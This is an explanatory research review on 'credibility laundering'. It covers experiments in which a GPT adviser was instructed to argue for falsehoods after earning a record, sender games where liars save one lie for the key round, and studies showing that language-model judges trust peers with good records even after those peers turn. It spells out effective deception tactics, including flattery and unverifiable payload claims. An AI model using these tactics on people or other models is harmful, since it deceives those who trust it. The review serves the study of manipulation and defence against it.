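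Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing, and rated their confidence in each answer.

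Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and had allowed it to make false statements. The first four conversations covered the participant's two most confident correct answers and two most confident wrong answers. An always-right advisor therefore backed the two correct answers and corrected the two errors. An always-wrong advisor endorsed the errors and argued against the correct answers, and a half-right advisor was right about two of the four questions. On the fifth question, every advisor disagreed with the participant.

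The always-right adviser comes close to making staged corrections. It corrected false beliefs, then argued for a falsehood on the last question if the participant had started with the right answer. But the falsehoods it corrected were not easy ones. Participants had given these first four answers with an average confidence of about 90%, so learning that they were wrong must have surprised them. Those who got feedback also learned within minutes that the adviser was right. On Porter's account, such corrections should win more trust than posts about magnets and onions.

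### When people learned the answers

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one that the participant had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The always-right adviser persuaded 95% of its listeners, the half-right adviser 80% and the always-wrong adviser 61%. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched answers by chance.

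About half of the participants heard an argument for a false answer to the last question. The always-right adviser persuaded 96% of them (23 of 24), and the half-right adviser persuaded 71% (15 of 21). These groups are small, but few other experiments test so directly whether people believe a falsehood from a source that has just corrected them. Participants were not measurably better at resisting false answers than true ones. Across all three groups, advisers persuaded 82% of people when they argued for a false answer and 76% when they argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

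The people who followed the always-right adviser reasoned well, and it would be unfair to call them gullible. They hardly knew the answer themselves, and the adviser had been right four times out of four, which someone guessing would manage one time in sixteen. Like the trusting follower in Sobel's model, they lost out by trusting a source that had given them no reason for suspicion.

The 61% who followed the always-wrong adviser are harder to defend. When a question has only two answers, a reliably wrong adviser is as useful as a reliably right one, because the listener can pick the other answer. The participants given this adviser knew it was poor. Even though most had just followed its advice, they rated their likelihood of doing so in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

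### When nobody confirmed the record

The second experiment, with 128 students, used the same conversations but did not show participants the correct answers. Participants had no independent way to tell whether the adviser's four earlier arguments were accurate, so the adviser's record made no difference. On the last question, the always-right adviser persuaded 90% of people, the half-right adviser 88% and the always-wrong adviser 89%.

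When the adviser disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 54% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Many participants therefore kept a correct answer despite the adviser's fluent arguments, but they were no less likely to follow its advice later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

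Another explanation is that people find a source more credible when it agrees with them, as in the simpler of the Bayesian models that Collins and colleagues compared. Jones and colleagues had each adviser agree with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two, because earlier work had suggested that people learn from agreement. Participants without feedback therefore had little reason to prefer one adviser to another, so the quiz experiments cannot show whether an account that only refutes claims its followers already reject would gain credibility without feedback.

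People can sometimes judge an adviser without seeing the correct answers. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to guess when historical events happened and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range of possible dates. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 shows that they know little about history. People can learn less about an adviser from a choice between two answers, and a fluent chatbot can make an odd answer sound reasonable.

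### Talking people out of a correct answer

The first two experiments made persuasion easy by ending with a question that participants knew little about. For the third, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which they had not done in the first two experiments, run at different times.

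The table shows the share of people each adviser persuaded on the last question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure listener, with feedback | Unsure listener, no feedback | Confident and correct listener, with feedback | Confident and correct listener, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
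| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, two thirds of the always-right adviser's listeners gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with about a fifth of the always-wrong adviser's listeners. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive than the always-right one, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two figures for the always-right adviser, 67% and 38%, are the most informative about credibility laundering. Both groups had four conversations with an accurate adviser and then heard it argue for a falsehood. They differed only in whether they had learned that the adviser was right in those four conversations. Jones and colleagues did not separately test the difference between the two figures, but with about 50 people in each group it is probably too large to be due to chance. Learning that the adviser had been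 right seems to have made the falsehood much more believable.

Feedback may have worked partly by making participants doubt themselves, since they learned from it that two of the answers they had been surest of were wrong. Self-doubt can't be the whole explanation, because participants with the always-wrong adviser learned the same thing about their own answers and mostly kept their last answer. But self-doubt and confidence in the adviser could reinforce each other. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

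A deceiver who refutes easy falsehoods does not benefit from followers doubting themselves, because the refutations do not reveal any mistake of the followers' own. After learning that an onion in the sock does not cure pneumonia, they will be as sure as before of what they know about blood pressure tablets.

The last question also made it easy for trust to carry over, because it came from the same quiz as the others and the adviser had no apparent stake in the answer. The health account's owner, by contrast, makes money from the extract.

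Confidence in a correct belief gave some protection. Combining first and last conversations from all four experiments, the researchers estimated that arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood gave the AI adviser an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the listener was 90% confident of the opposite answer, but only about one point when the listener was 50% confident. A deceiver would therefore do better to choose a payload claim on which the audience has no firm view. Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the sourdough starter reached half its final size on day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

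### Arguments, flattery and bare assertions

Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. When participants received feedback, the message on the last question persuaded 25% of them if the earlier messages had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. An accurate record helped even when the source offered no argument, although far fewer people were persuaded by these messages than by an adviser they could talk to.

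On the researchers' main measure, a good record did not help the adviser significantly more in conversation than without it. This suggests that the adviser did not need a personal relationship with its listeners. They may simply have learned that its answers were reliable. An account that posts short corrections and never talks to its followers could benefit in the same way.

The researchers also looked for conversational habits associated with success, and flattery stood out. When the adviser flattered the listener in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the listener had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

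People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more difficult to persuade. People who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were more often right at the start, but were no better at resisting the adviser. If the same holds outside a quiz, a nurse who follows the health account might start with more accurate beliefs than other followers and still be just as easy to mislead.

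### Keeping trust and gaining it

Trust in the AI advisers was high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. After four accurate answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. An adviser that had been right half the time persuaded only 55%, so being right every time mainly kept an adviser from losing trust.

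Yaniv and Kleinberger similarly found, in four studies, that advisers' reputations formed quickly and that a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. They measured how much weight people gave to advice in three of the studies and how much people would pay for it in the fourth. This asymmetry need not be a bias, since one error can be stronger evidence than one more correct answer.

However, the comparison between 83% and 90% understates how much a good record can increase persuasion. Most of the claims in the first conversations were true, but half of those in the last were false, and people found false claims harder to accept. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using only first conversations in which the adviser was as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth. In this comparison, persuasion rose from 74% to 90% after a clean record, a difference less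 likely to be due to chance than the one between 83% and 90%. When they included every first conversation and adjusted statistically for whether the claims were true, the evidence for an increase was weaker again.

The earlier experiments also show signs that an accurate record makes an adviser more persuasive. In the first, the always-right adviser won 80% of its disagreements in the opening conversation and 95% in the fourth, while the half-right adviser's share fell from 77% to 54%. But in the third experiment, agreement with the always-right adviser rose with or without feedback, so some of these increases may not be due to a confirmed record.

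A source that already persuades more than 80% of people has little room to improve. The benefit of a confirmed record was easier to see in the third experiment, where the adviser advised people who were sure of the truth.

### Human advisers

For their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults in the United States online and had some of them act as advisers. Some participants received advice from these people and others from GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and the last question was one they had been confident about, rightly or wrongly. The always-right AI persuaded 90% of people and the half-right AI 55%. An always-right human persuaded 51% and a half-right human 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

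Participants do not seem to have given the human advisors' views less weight because they came from humans. The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor", and those who talked to a person could not tell whether the advisor was human or an AI. Those who wrongly guessed that it was an AI were about as likely to agree with the advisor as those who guessed correctly.

A better explanation is that the human advisers often defended correct answers badly. The researchers had assigned them positions at random, and many knew little about the subject. Even when arguing for the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One adviser claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A listener who then learns that the adviser's answer was right may attribute it to luck.

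Human advisers were also poor liars. On the last question, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. When they had first given the right answer themselves and then had to argue for the wrong one, they succeeded only 26% of the time. The volunteers had no practice and no financial stake in persuading anybody, so a professional would probably do better. Still, these results suggest that a record of being right adds little credibility to a source whose explanations make it look ignorant.

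### Mistake or deceit

Participants were much better at noticing that an adviser had been wrong than at working out why. After the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 for the always-wrong adviser, and both were 4.9 for the half-right adviser. The advisers had in fact been instructed to argue for wrong answers, but participants thought an honest mistake was about equally likely.

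In the quiz this confusion did little harm, because an adviser who is wrong deserves less trust whatever the reason. But the confusion could help a deceiver who wants to lie more than once, as it helps the manipulators in Benabou and Laroque's model. A follower who thinks the advice about the extract was an honest mistake may trust the health account again after its next few accurate posts.

### A game with one important round

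Ettinger and Jehiel introduce their experiment with a story from Robert Cialdini's book on influence. When the first guest in a large dinner party chose a starter, a waiter named Vincent would say that the dish was not at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. This led the guests to think he cared more about their meal than about the bill, and he then recommended the most expensive wine.

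Ettinger and Jehiel turned a version of Sobel's model into a game of 20 rounds. In each round, a sender sees whether a hidden number is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it, which may be false. The receiver picks any number between 0 and 1, scores more the closer the pick is to the hidden number, and then finds out whether the message was true. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth. The others are people, who earn more the further the receiver's pick is from the hidden number.

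The receivers knew how many senders were computers and that human senders lied about half the time on average, but not how the human senders made their money. They had to decide how far to trust each message. Suppose the message in the fifth round is 1. A receiver who picks 0.9 gets 495 points if the message is true and 95 if it is false. A cautious receiver who picks 0.5 gets 375 either way.

In the main version, 28% of human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. If all players had reasoned perfectly about one another, only about 14% would have done so, and the tactic would have earned them no more than any other. But these senders earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who first lied earlier. If a receiver had ignored every message and always picked 0.5, the sender would have earned 225.

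The tactic worked because most receivers did not anticipate the important round. By the fifth round, slightly more than half of the senders with a clean record were about to lie, so the best choice was close to 0.5. On average, receivers instead picked a number less than 0.3 away from the message, much as they had in the fourth round. Of the 212 receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% grew more trusting or stayed equally trusting in every round, including the fifth. Only 24% followed the same pattern through the fourth round and then became cautious in the fifth. The cautious receivers could expect 695 points over the first five rounds, compared with 615 for the trusting ones.

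### The right average applied to the wrong round

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the trusting receivers' mistake as coarse reasoning. These receivers knew that human senders lied half the time, and treated each message as if it had an independent 50% chance of being a lie. They ignored the possibility of a sender saving the first lie for the round that mattered.

At the start, the odds that the sender is a truthful computer are 1 to 4. A computer always tells the truth and a coin-tossing human would do so half the time, so each true message doubles the odds. After four true messages the odds are 4 to 1, and the receiver is 80% sure of facing a computer. The other 20% is the chance of facing a human, who would lie half the time, so the receiver expects a lie in the fifth round only 10% of the time, but the actual rate was about 50%.

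Unlike the follower who was too sure of the health account, these receivers knew how often deceivers tell the truth on average. The figure still misled most of them because they did not consider when the truths and lies would come. Warning people that a certain share of a source's claims are false may therefore do little to protect them from a lie the source has saved for an important occasion.

About a quarter of players on each side seemed to reason more carefully. Ettinger and Jehiel chose this figure to match the share of deceptive senders in the main version, so that match isn't independent evidence for their theory. The stronger evidence is that roughly the same share of receivers turned cautious, and that the theory also fits some other versions of the game. When only one sender in ten was a computer, perfect reasoners would have used the tactic about half as often, but its use barely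 changed.

Ettinger and Jehiel's theory failed in a shorter version of the game, which ended after the important round. Only 5% of senders in that version told four truths and then a lie, and many seemed to choose between truth and lies at random. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that players may reason differently about a simpler game. The long version also required each human sender to send nine to eleven lies and make the rest of their messages true, whereas the short one had no quota. People who have to tell about ten truths anyway may be more likely to think of telling some of them first. If so, the 28% figure would be a poor guide to how often people invent the tactic themselves.

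### Learning from having been deceived

Experience made receivers more careful. Each session of the main version had five games, with new pairs each time. In the last two games, 30% of receivers who had already met a sender using the tactic became cautious in the important round, compared with 3% of those who had not.

Receivers learned faster when they knew what the human senders wanted. In one version of the experiment, Ettinger and Jehiel told everybody how both sides earned points. Senders who used the tactic did much better than the others in the first two games, scoring 375 points against 298 in the first and 386 against 257 in the second. In the last three games, they had no clear advantage. By then, 60% of receivers who had met the tactic before turned cautious, compared with 17% of those who had not.

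A deceiver can therefore expect the best results from people who have never fallen for the tactic. Knowing the source's motives did not by itself protect people. The health account's followers might know that its owner sells the extract and still be deceived the first time. If they found out, they would probably be harder to deceive again. But as Ettinger and Jehiel point out, inexperienced people keep replacing those who have learned.

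### An adviser whose intentions change

People can follow a change in an adviser's intentions if they expect one and find out each time whether the advice was good. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), 16 pairs of young men played a game in which a player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green, and an adviser held up a blue or green card to advise him. The player saw the true odds on a pie chart, while the adviser got a tip that was right 80% of the time.

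The researchers set the bonuses so that the adviser had a reason to help at first and to mislead later. The adviser earned the largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points, but the player needed more than 65 to earn any bonus. The adviser therefore did best by helping the player reach 35 points and then keeping him from going past 50. If the player got past 50, the adviser could help again and aim for a smaller bonus at 95 to 110. The researchers told players beforehand that the adviser had incentives of his own and that his intentions might change.

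Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 mathematical models of how the players made their choices. In the most successful model, players estimated both how accurate the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing. When they thought his intentions were stable, players acted more consistently on their estimate of the advice. Players predicted correctly in 73% of rounds and on average earned the smaller of their two bonuses.

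This is encouraging, but the players had protections that the followers of a deceptive account usually lack. They knew that the adviser might turn against them, they learned the result of every round, and they could lose little in any one round. They also had the pie chart, which they weighted more heavily than the advice. Most advisers deceived them only mildly, since the recommendations were correct 74% of the time and the tips behind them only 80%. A deceiver who lies once, when it matters most, leaves people no later round in which to adjust. Until then, a long and steady record would make the deceiver's intentions look stable and so encourage people to act on the advice.

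In a control version, the researchers blindfolded the adviser, who picked cards from decks whose cards were right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck a card came from, but they gave the advice less weight and predicted correctly only 64% of the time. In the main version, knowing that a person was deliberately choosing the advice may have helped players notice when it changed.

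Later work supports part of this account. In *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026) showed 43 volunteers recordings of the original advisers while measuring the volunteers' electrical brain activity. Signals related to errors in the advice came earlier than signals related to changes in the adviser's intentions, as the model predicted. But the task is a poor way to identify who is easily misled. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) gave it to 39 people twice, two weeks apart, and found most of the measures too inconsistent to reveal much about any individual.

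### Corrections that are easy to make

None of these researchers varied how easy the earlier truths were to tell. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the adviser corrected errors that people firmly believed. In Ettinger and Jehiel's, the senders reported numbers that the receiver could not have guessed, and they gave up a chance to mislead each time they told the truth. Both kinds of truth should earn more trust than refuting a claim that everybody already rejects.

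A small change to the quiz would test the difference. One group's adviser could correct two errors that participants held confidently, as before. Another group's adviser could refute two claims that participants already knew to be false, such as that the Sun goes round the Earth. Both advisers would then argue for the same falsehood, and a third group would hear only that falsehood, from an adviser with no record. If the second adviser persuaded about as many people as the first, and more than the third, a deceiver could gain belief by refuting claims that people already knew to be false. If the second adviser did no better than the third, the deceiver would have to correct errors that people actually believe.

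It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Most participants were students. The older adults in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment also relied more on an AI with a better record, so the effect of feedback is less likely to be limited to students, but the researchers did not test these adults without feedback. Participants in the quiz earned nothing for correct answers, and the questions had little to do with people's health, politics or loyalties. The researchers measured belief immediately after the conversation, so some participants may have returned to their original answers the next day.

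The quiz lasted one sitting, but a real account can publish corrections for years. A longer record could be more convincing, though people might forget most of it, or remember the corrections without remembering who made them. Jones and colleagues also gave participants either a definite answer after every conversation or no answer at all. Outside a quiz, feedback is often late or unclear, as with advice about diet or money, and people may not know whether to trust its source.

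A deceiver can exploit these differences in feedback. The health account's followers can check each of its corrections quickly, confirming in a minute, for example, that seawater does not reverse diabetes. But those who replace their blood pressure tablets with the extract may feel well for years, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so they would get no sign that the account had lied.

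## Experiments on language models: how they weigh a source

Language models usually give a suggested answer more weight when it comes from a better source, but the difference is often far too small. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models four-option questions from a standard test of academic knowledge. Some prompts added a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. The researchers ran each prompt 200 or 500 times to measure how often the model chose each answer.

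The experiments measured a hint's effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, as Bayes' rule does, so a hint that adds 2 units multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The average shift was roughly the same whether a model had chosen the answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint.

The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 3.9 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 3.4 in Gemma 4 E2B. The dog's hint raised them by 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma, which multiplied the odds by about 11 and 8. One passage of Qwen's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

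### A source that is never right

It is hard to establish how accurate a source such as a dog would be on academic questions, so Guo and colleagues also gave Qwen and Gemma hints from an "independent predictor" and stated how often it was right. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, it names a given answer with probability *r* when that answer is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3*r*/(1 − *r*), and its logarithm is the shift a perfect reasoner would make in the log-odds of that answer. The shift is zero at 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. Below 25%, the hint should make the answer less likely.

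Suppose a model has no idea which answer is right and gives each option a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. A hint from a predictor that is right 25% of the time is then worthless. Gemma's average shift for such a hint was 1.59 units, which multiplies the odds by 4.9. The odds become 4.9 to 3, which gives the suggested answer a 62% chance. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of accuracy.

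| How often the predictor is said to be right | Correct belief in its answer | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65% | 71% |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 81% |
| 25% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 69% | 95% |

These are average effects, and individual questions varied widely. The stated accuracy of a source made little difference to either model, and both moved towards an answer from a source that was never right. Their mistake was not simply too much trust, because Qwen trusted the predictor that was right 95% of the time about as much as it should have, and Gemma trusted it too little. A deceiver would gain little from building a reputation with such a receiver, because a source with no reputation would be almost as persuasive.

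The models could move away from an answer when given a more direct prompt to do so. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 units in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. When the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the suggested answer still gained 0.44 units on average, enough to raise a 25% chance to 34%. A warning not to rely on a retrieved excerpt reduced the excerpt's influence by one or two units but did not remove it.

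Training may be partly responsible. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following hints from an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative one more. The researchers lacked the training checkpoints to check whether the same thing had happened to Qwen and Gemma.

### Larger models

Running each prompt hundreds of times is expensive, so Guo and colleagues used only models with about two to four billion parameters. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four larger models in English and four Indian languages. They repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, adding that a source with 20%, 50% or 90% accuracy had chosen a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched to that answer.

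| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the number given for the source's reliability, at least when it was high. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to it, but GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answers, while Qwen gave up more than a quarter of its correct ones. A model that is insensitive to a source's reliability can therefore keep its own answers too often or give them up too easily.

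The smallest figures may be noise, since Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong answer when no source had suggested it. They turned off extended reasoning where they could. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is not necessarily a mistake if the model was unsure of its first answer.

The four models switched answers 41% of the time when told "A subject expert chose option X", with no number attached, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had chosen X. A label can give a source credibility it has not earned, as with the Conservative press office's "factcheckUK" account.

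Models may also draw on what they learned in training about a real source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers and then told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure. The models changed their answers about as much for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards accurate claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Instructions such as to rate the outlet before answering helped somewhat.

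### Knowing the record and using it

A deceiver who stages corrections depends on the receiver learning from a track record, rather than reading a label or a percentage. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models know which of two sources has the better record, and separately whether this affects which source they believe. They wrote 500 scenarios about things like schedules and the location of objects. In one test, two sources disagreed; one had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved.

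With only two possible answers, a source that has been right half the time provides no information, so a model should always choose the source with the better record. Swapping the two sources' records should then change how often the model chooses a given source by 100 percentage points.

| Model | How often it identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records, in points |
|---|---|---|
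| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but they differed as much as possible in whether they used that knowledge. A developer therefore can't use a judge's answer about which source is more reliable to tell whether a good record can sway that judge. The test does not show how confident the models were, because it forced them to choose. GPT-6 Sol would score 100 even if it only slightly preferred the better source.

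GPT-5.4's low score fits its small response to stated percentages in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment. But its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from independent observations or from the same one.

Adding a few lines to the prompt can also make some models rely on records they would otherwise ignore. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the scenario, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B. When they organised the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64. The effect went from 5 points to 65 in Qwen3.6-27B, but never exceeded 1 in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A source might have a similar effect by reciting its own successes, for instance if a coding model listed the bugs it had caught and then described its own patch, but nobody tested this.

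A source's track record mattered much less when the scenario included a trusted report that settled the question. Most of the models then answered almost perfectly. A deceiver would therefore need to choose a false claim that the judge can't check against a trusted source.

### From river levels to fevers

The payload claim may also concern a different subject from the corrections. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far a track record carries over to other subjects. In an invented village, two people, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. Six models saw a log of twenty weeks in which one forecaster had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. The models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100.

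The models rated a new prediction about the river 16 to 41 points higher when it came from the better forecaster than when it came from the worse one. Five of the six also rated the better forecaster's claims about the hidden causes of local events 18 to 30 points higher, such as the claim that goat pens caused a summer fever. Knowing the river is poor evidence of knowing about fevers, so these models seem to have formed a more general impression of the source, as people often do. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, used the forecaster's track record to rate new forecasts but hardly for anything else.

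The record did not carry over to every claim. When the forecasters blamed the fever on the spirits of a burial ground, the one with the better record had an advantage of less than 6 points in every model, partly because the models gave claims about spirits almost no chance to begin with. But when Guan told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where spirits existed, the gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models that had used the record more widely.

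The forecaster's stated method also mattered. Some prompts said that the better forecaster read a marked post in the water, and others said that a river spirit provided the forecasts. With the same log, crediting a spirit cut the better forecaster's advantage on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points. Similarly, the health account's links to proper medical sources could help trust in it spread to other medical questions, because they suggest a method that would work for those too.

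The health account's two topics, sham cures and blood pressure, are also more closely related than river levels and fevers. However, Guan never said which causes were true, so the experiment tests whether trust carries over to a new claim but not whether it persists when a claim is false. It also compares a good forecaster with a poor one, so some of the good forecaster's advantage may come from distrust of the poor one.

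### Building a profile of each peer

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) aimed to train models to use their peers' track records properly when several models answer a question and one must decide which of the others to believe. Ordinary training, which rewarded small models for correct final answers, did not teach this, even in a setting where one peer had always been right and another always wrong. When the two peers swapped roles in the final test, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had learned to judge the current answers and mostly ignored the history.

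Their method, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model gets only the earlier questions and its peers' answers, and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. In one version, it also names the most trustworthy peer. In the second stage, the model gets this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model writes the profile before it gets the new question and answers, it can't simply rate highest whichever peer now sounds most convincing. For two small models, the researchers added training that rewarded naming the right peer.

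In the harder of the two settings, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave plausible arguments containing small errors. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.4% of questions correctly when it saw its peers' answers without any history, and 96.7% with profiles. Qwen 3-4B scored 85.6% with profiles, ten points more than a much larger Qwen model without them. Gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were ordinary models of different quality, all trying to answer correctly. The test sets were also small, at 90 and 40 questions.

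The example histories that Zhou and colleagues print show what each peer answered but not which answer was correct. The model must therefore judge the old answers itself, which it can do only for questions within its ability. On the easier test, Qwen 3-4B named the most reliable peer at least 97% of the time. On the other, a set of difficult science questions, it did so only about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

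This should help a deceiver who corrects easy falsehoods, because a peer gets full credit for being right about easy questions but may get none for being right about hard ones, just as patients may not credit a doctor who corrects a myth that most of them believe. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) based each peer's record entirely on how often it had agreed with the model, whether or not the shared answer was right. Neither group tested whether correct answers to easy questions earn a peer as much trust as correct answers to hard ones.

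### When a reliable peer turns

None of the peers in these experiments gave correct answers in order to win trust. But a profile describes only how often a peer was right and not its motive, so a peer that the researchers switch from right to wrong should affect the model much as a deliberate deceiver would.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) reports an early version of this test. Six peers answered questions correctly for several rounds, then all gave the same wrong answer in the last round. On average, the five models tested got 31.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone wrong, compared with 23.5% when the peers gave the wrong answer without any earlier rounds. For Llama3-70B, the error rate rose from 15% with no earlier rounds to 34% after one and 44% after five, but for Gemma2 it fell from 40% to 28%.

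The models were never told which answers were right. People in Jones and colleagues' quiz who weren't told either ignored an adviser's record, perhaps because the questions were too hard for them to judge the answers themselves. The models may have solved enough of the earlier questions to see that their peers were right. However, the comparison group had no earlier conversation, so a longer exchange of any kind might have had some of the same effect. The models also date from 2024 or before, and they faced six peers who all agreed.

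Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on models that used profiles. The peer with the best record gave a wrong answer to the new question, and a peer with a bad record gave the right one. The table shows accuracy on the easier test when the model saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning.

| Model | No history | Profile, reliable peer stays right | Profile, reliable peer turns |
|---|---|---|---|
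| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini would have scored 85.6% by answering alone, so trusting the wrong peer lowered its score by almost 40 points. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as proof that their method works, because a model that ignored the profiles would not have scored lower. They also warn that a trusted peer may later fail or become compromised, and that trust mechanisms could then become "vectors for manipulation".

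This test covers most of the four steps in credibility laundering, and the first column roughly shows how the model performs without the record. But the peer answered quiz questions instead of correcting anybody, and the researchers did not choose easy ones. The test also ended after one betrayal, so it can't show how quickly the models would have revised a profile. The second stage may make deception easier, since the model no longer sees the history and can't check whether the peer earned its reputation on questions that anyone could answer.

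### Checking the claim instead of the source

A model would need profiles less if it could judge each claim on its merits. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models can often spot false statistics but fail to use this ability when they combine several sources. Six models read a workplace conversation where four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sensible method but reported an impossible result. In one case, it gave a margin of error only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400 customers, when sampling error alone should make it about 4 points wide.

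When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, however, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method moved the models' estimates towards the source about 74% as far as adding valid ones did. The source had no track record, so work that looked careful was enough to earn it credit. DFRLab suspected that War on Fakes' annotated satellite images worked the same way.

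Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible margin in 29% of its written reasoning about customers, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases. In one example, it called the interval suspicious and then decided to give the analysis significant weight. The models also missed some fabrications when these were presented in isolation. Every model missed an impossible statistic about advertising returns at least three quarters of the time.

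Telling the models to think critically had no meaningful effect. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks reduced some models' trust in impossible figures, but also in valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. The strongest models seem to have been slightly more selective. On a scale where 0 means agreeing with the other sources and 1 means agreeing with the dissenter, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. But writing such a checklist requires already knowing what kind of fabrication to look for.

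### The cost of learning from records

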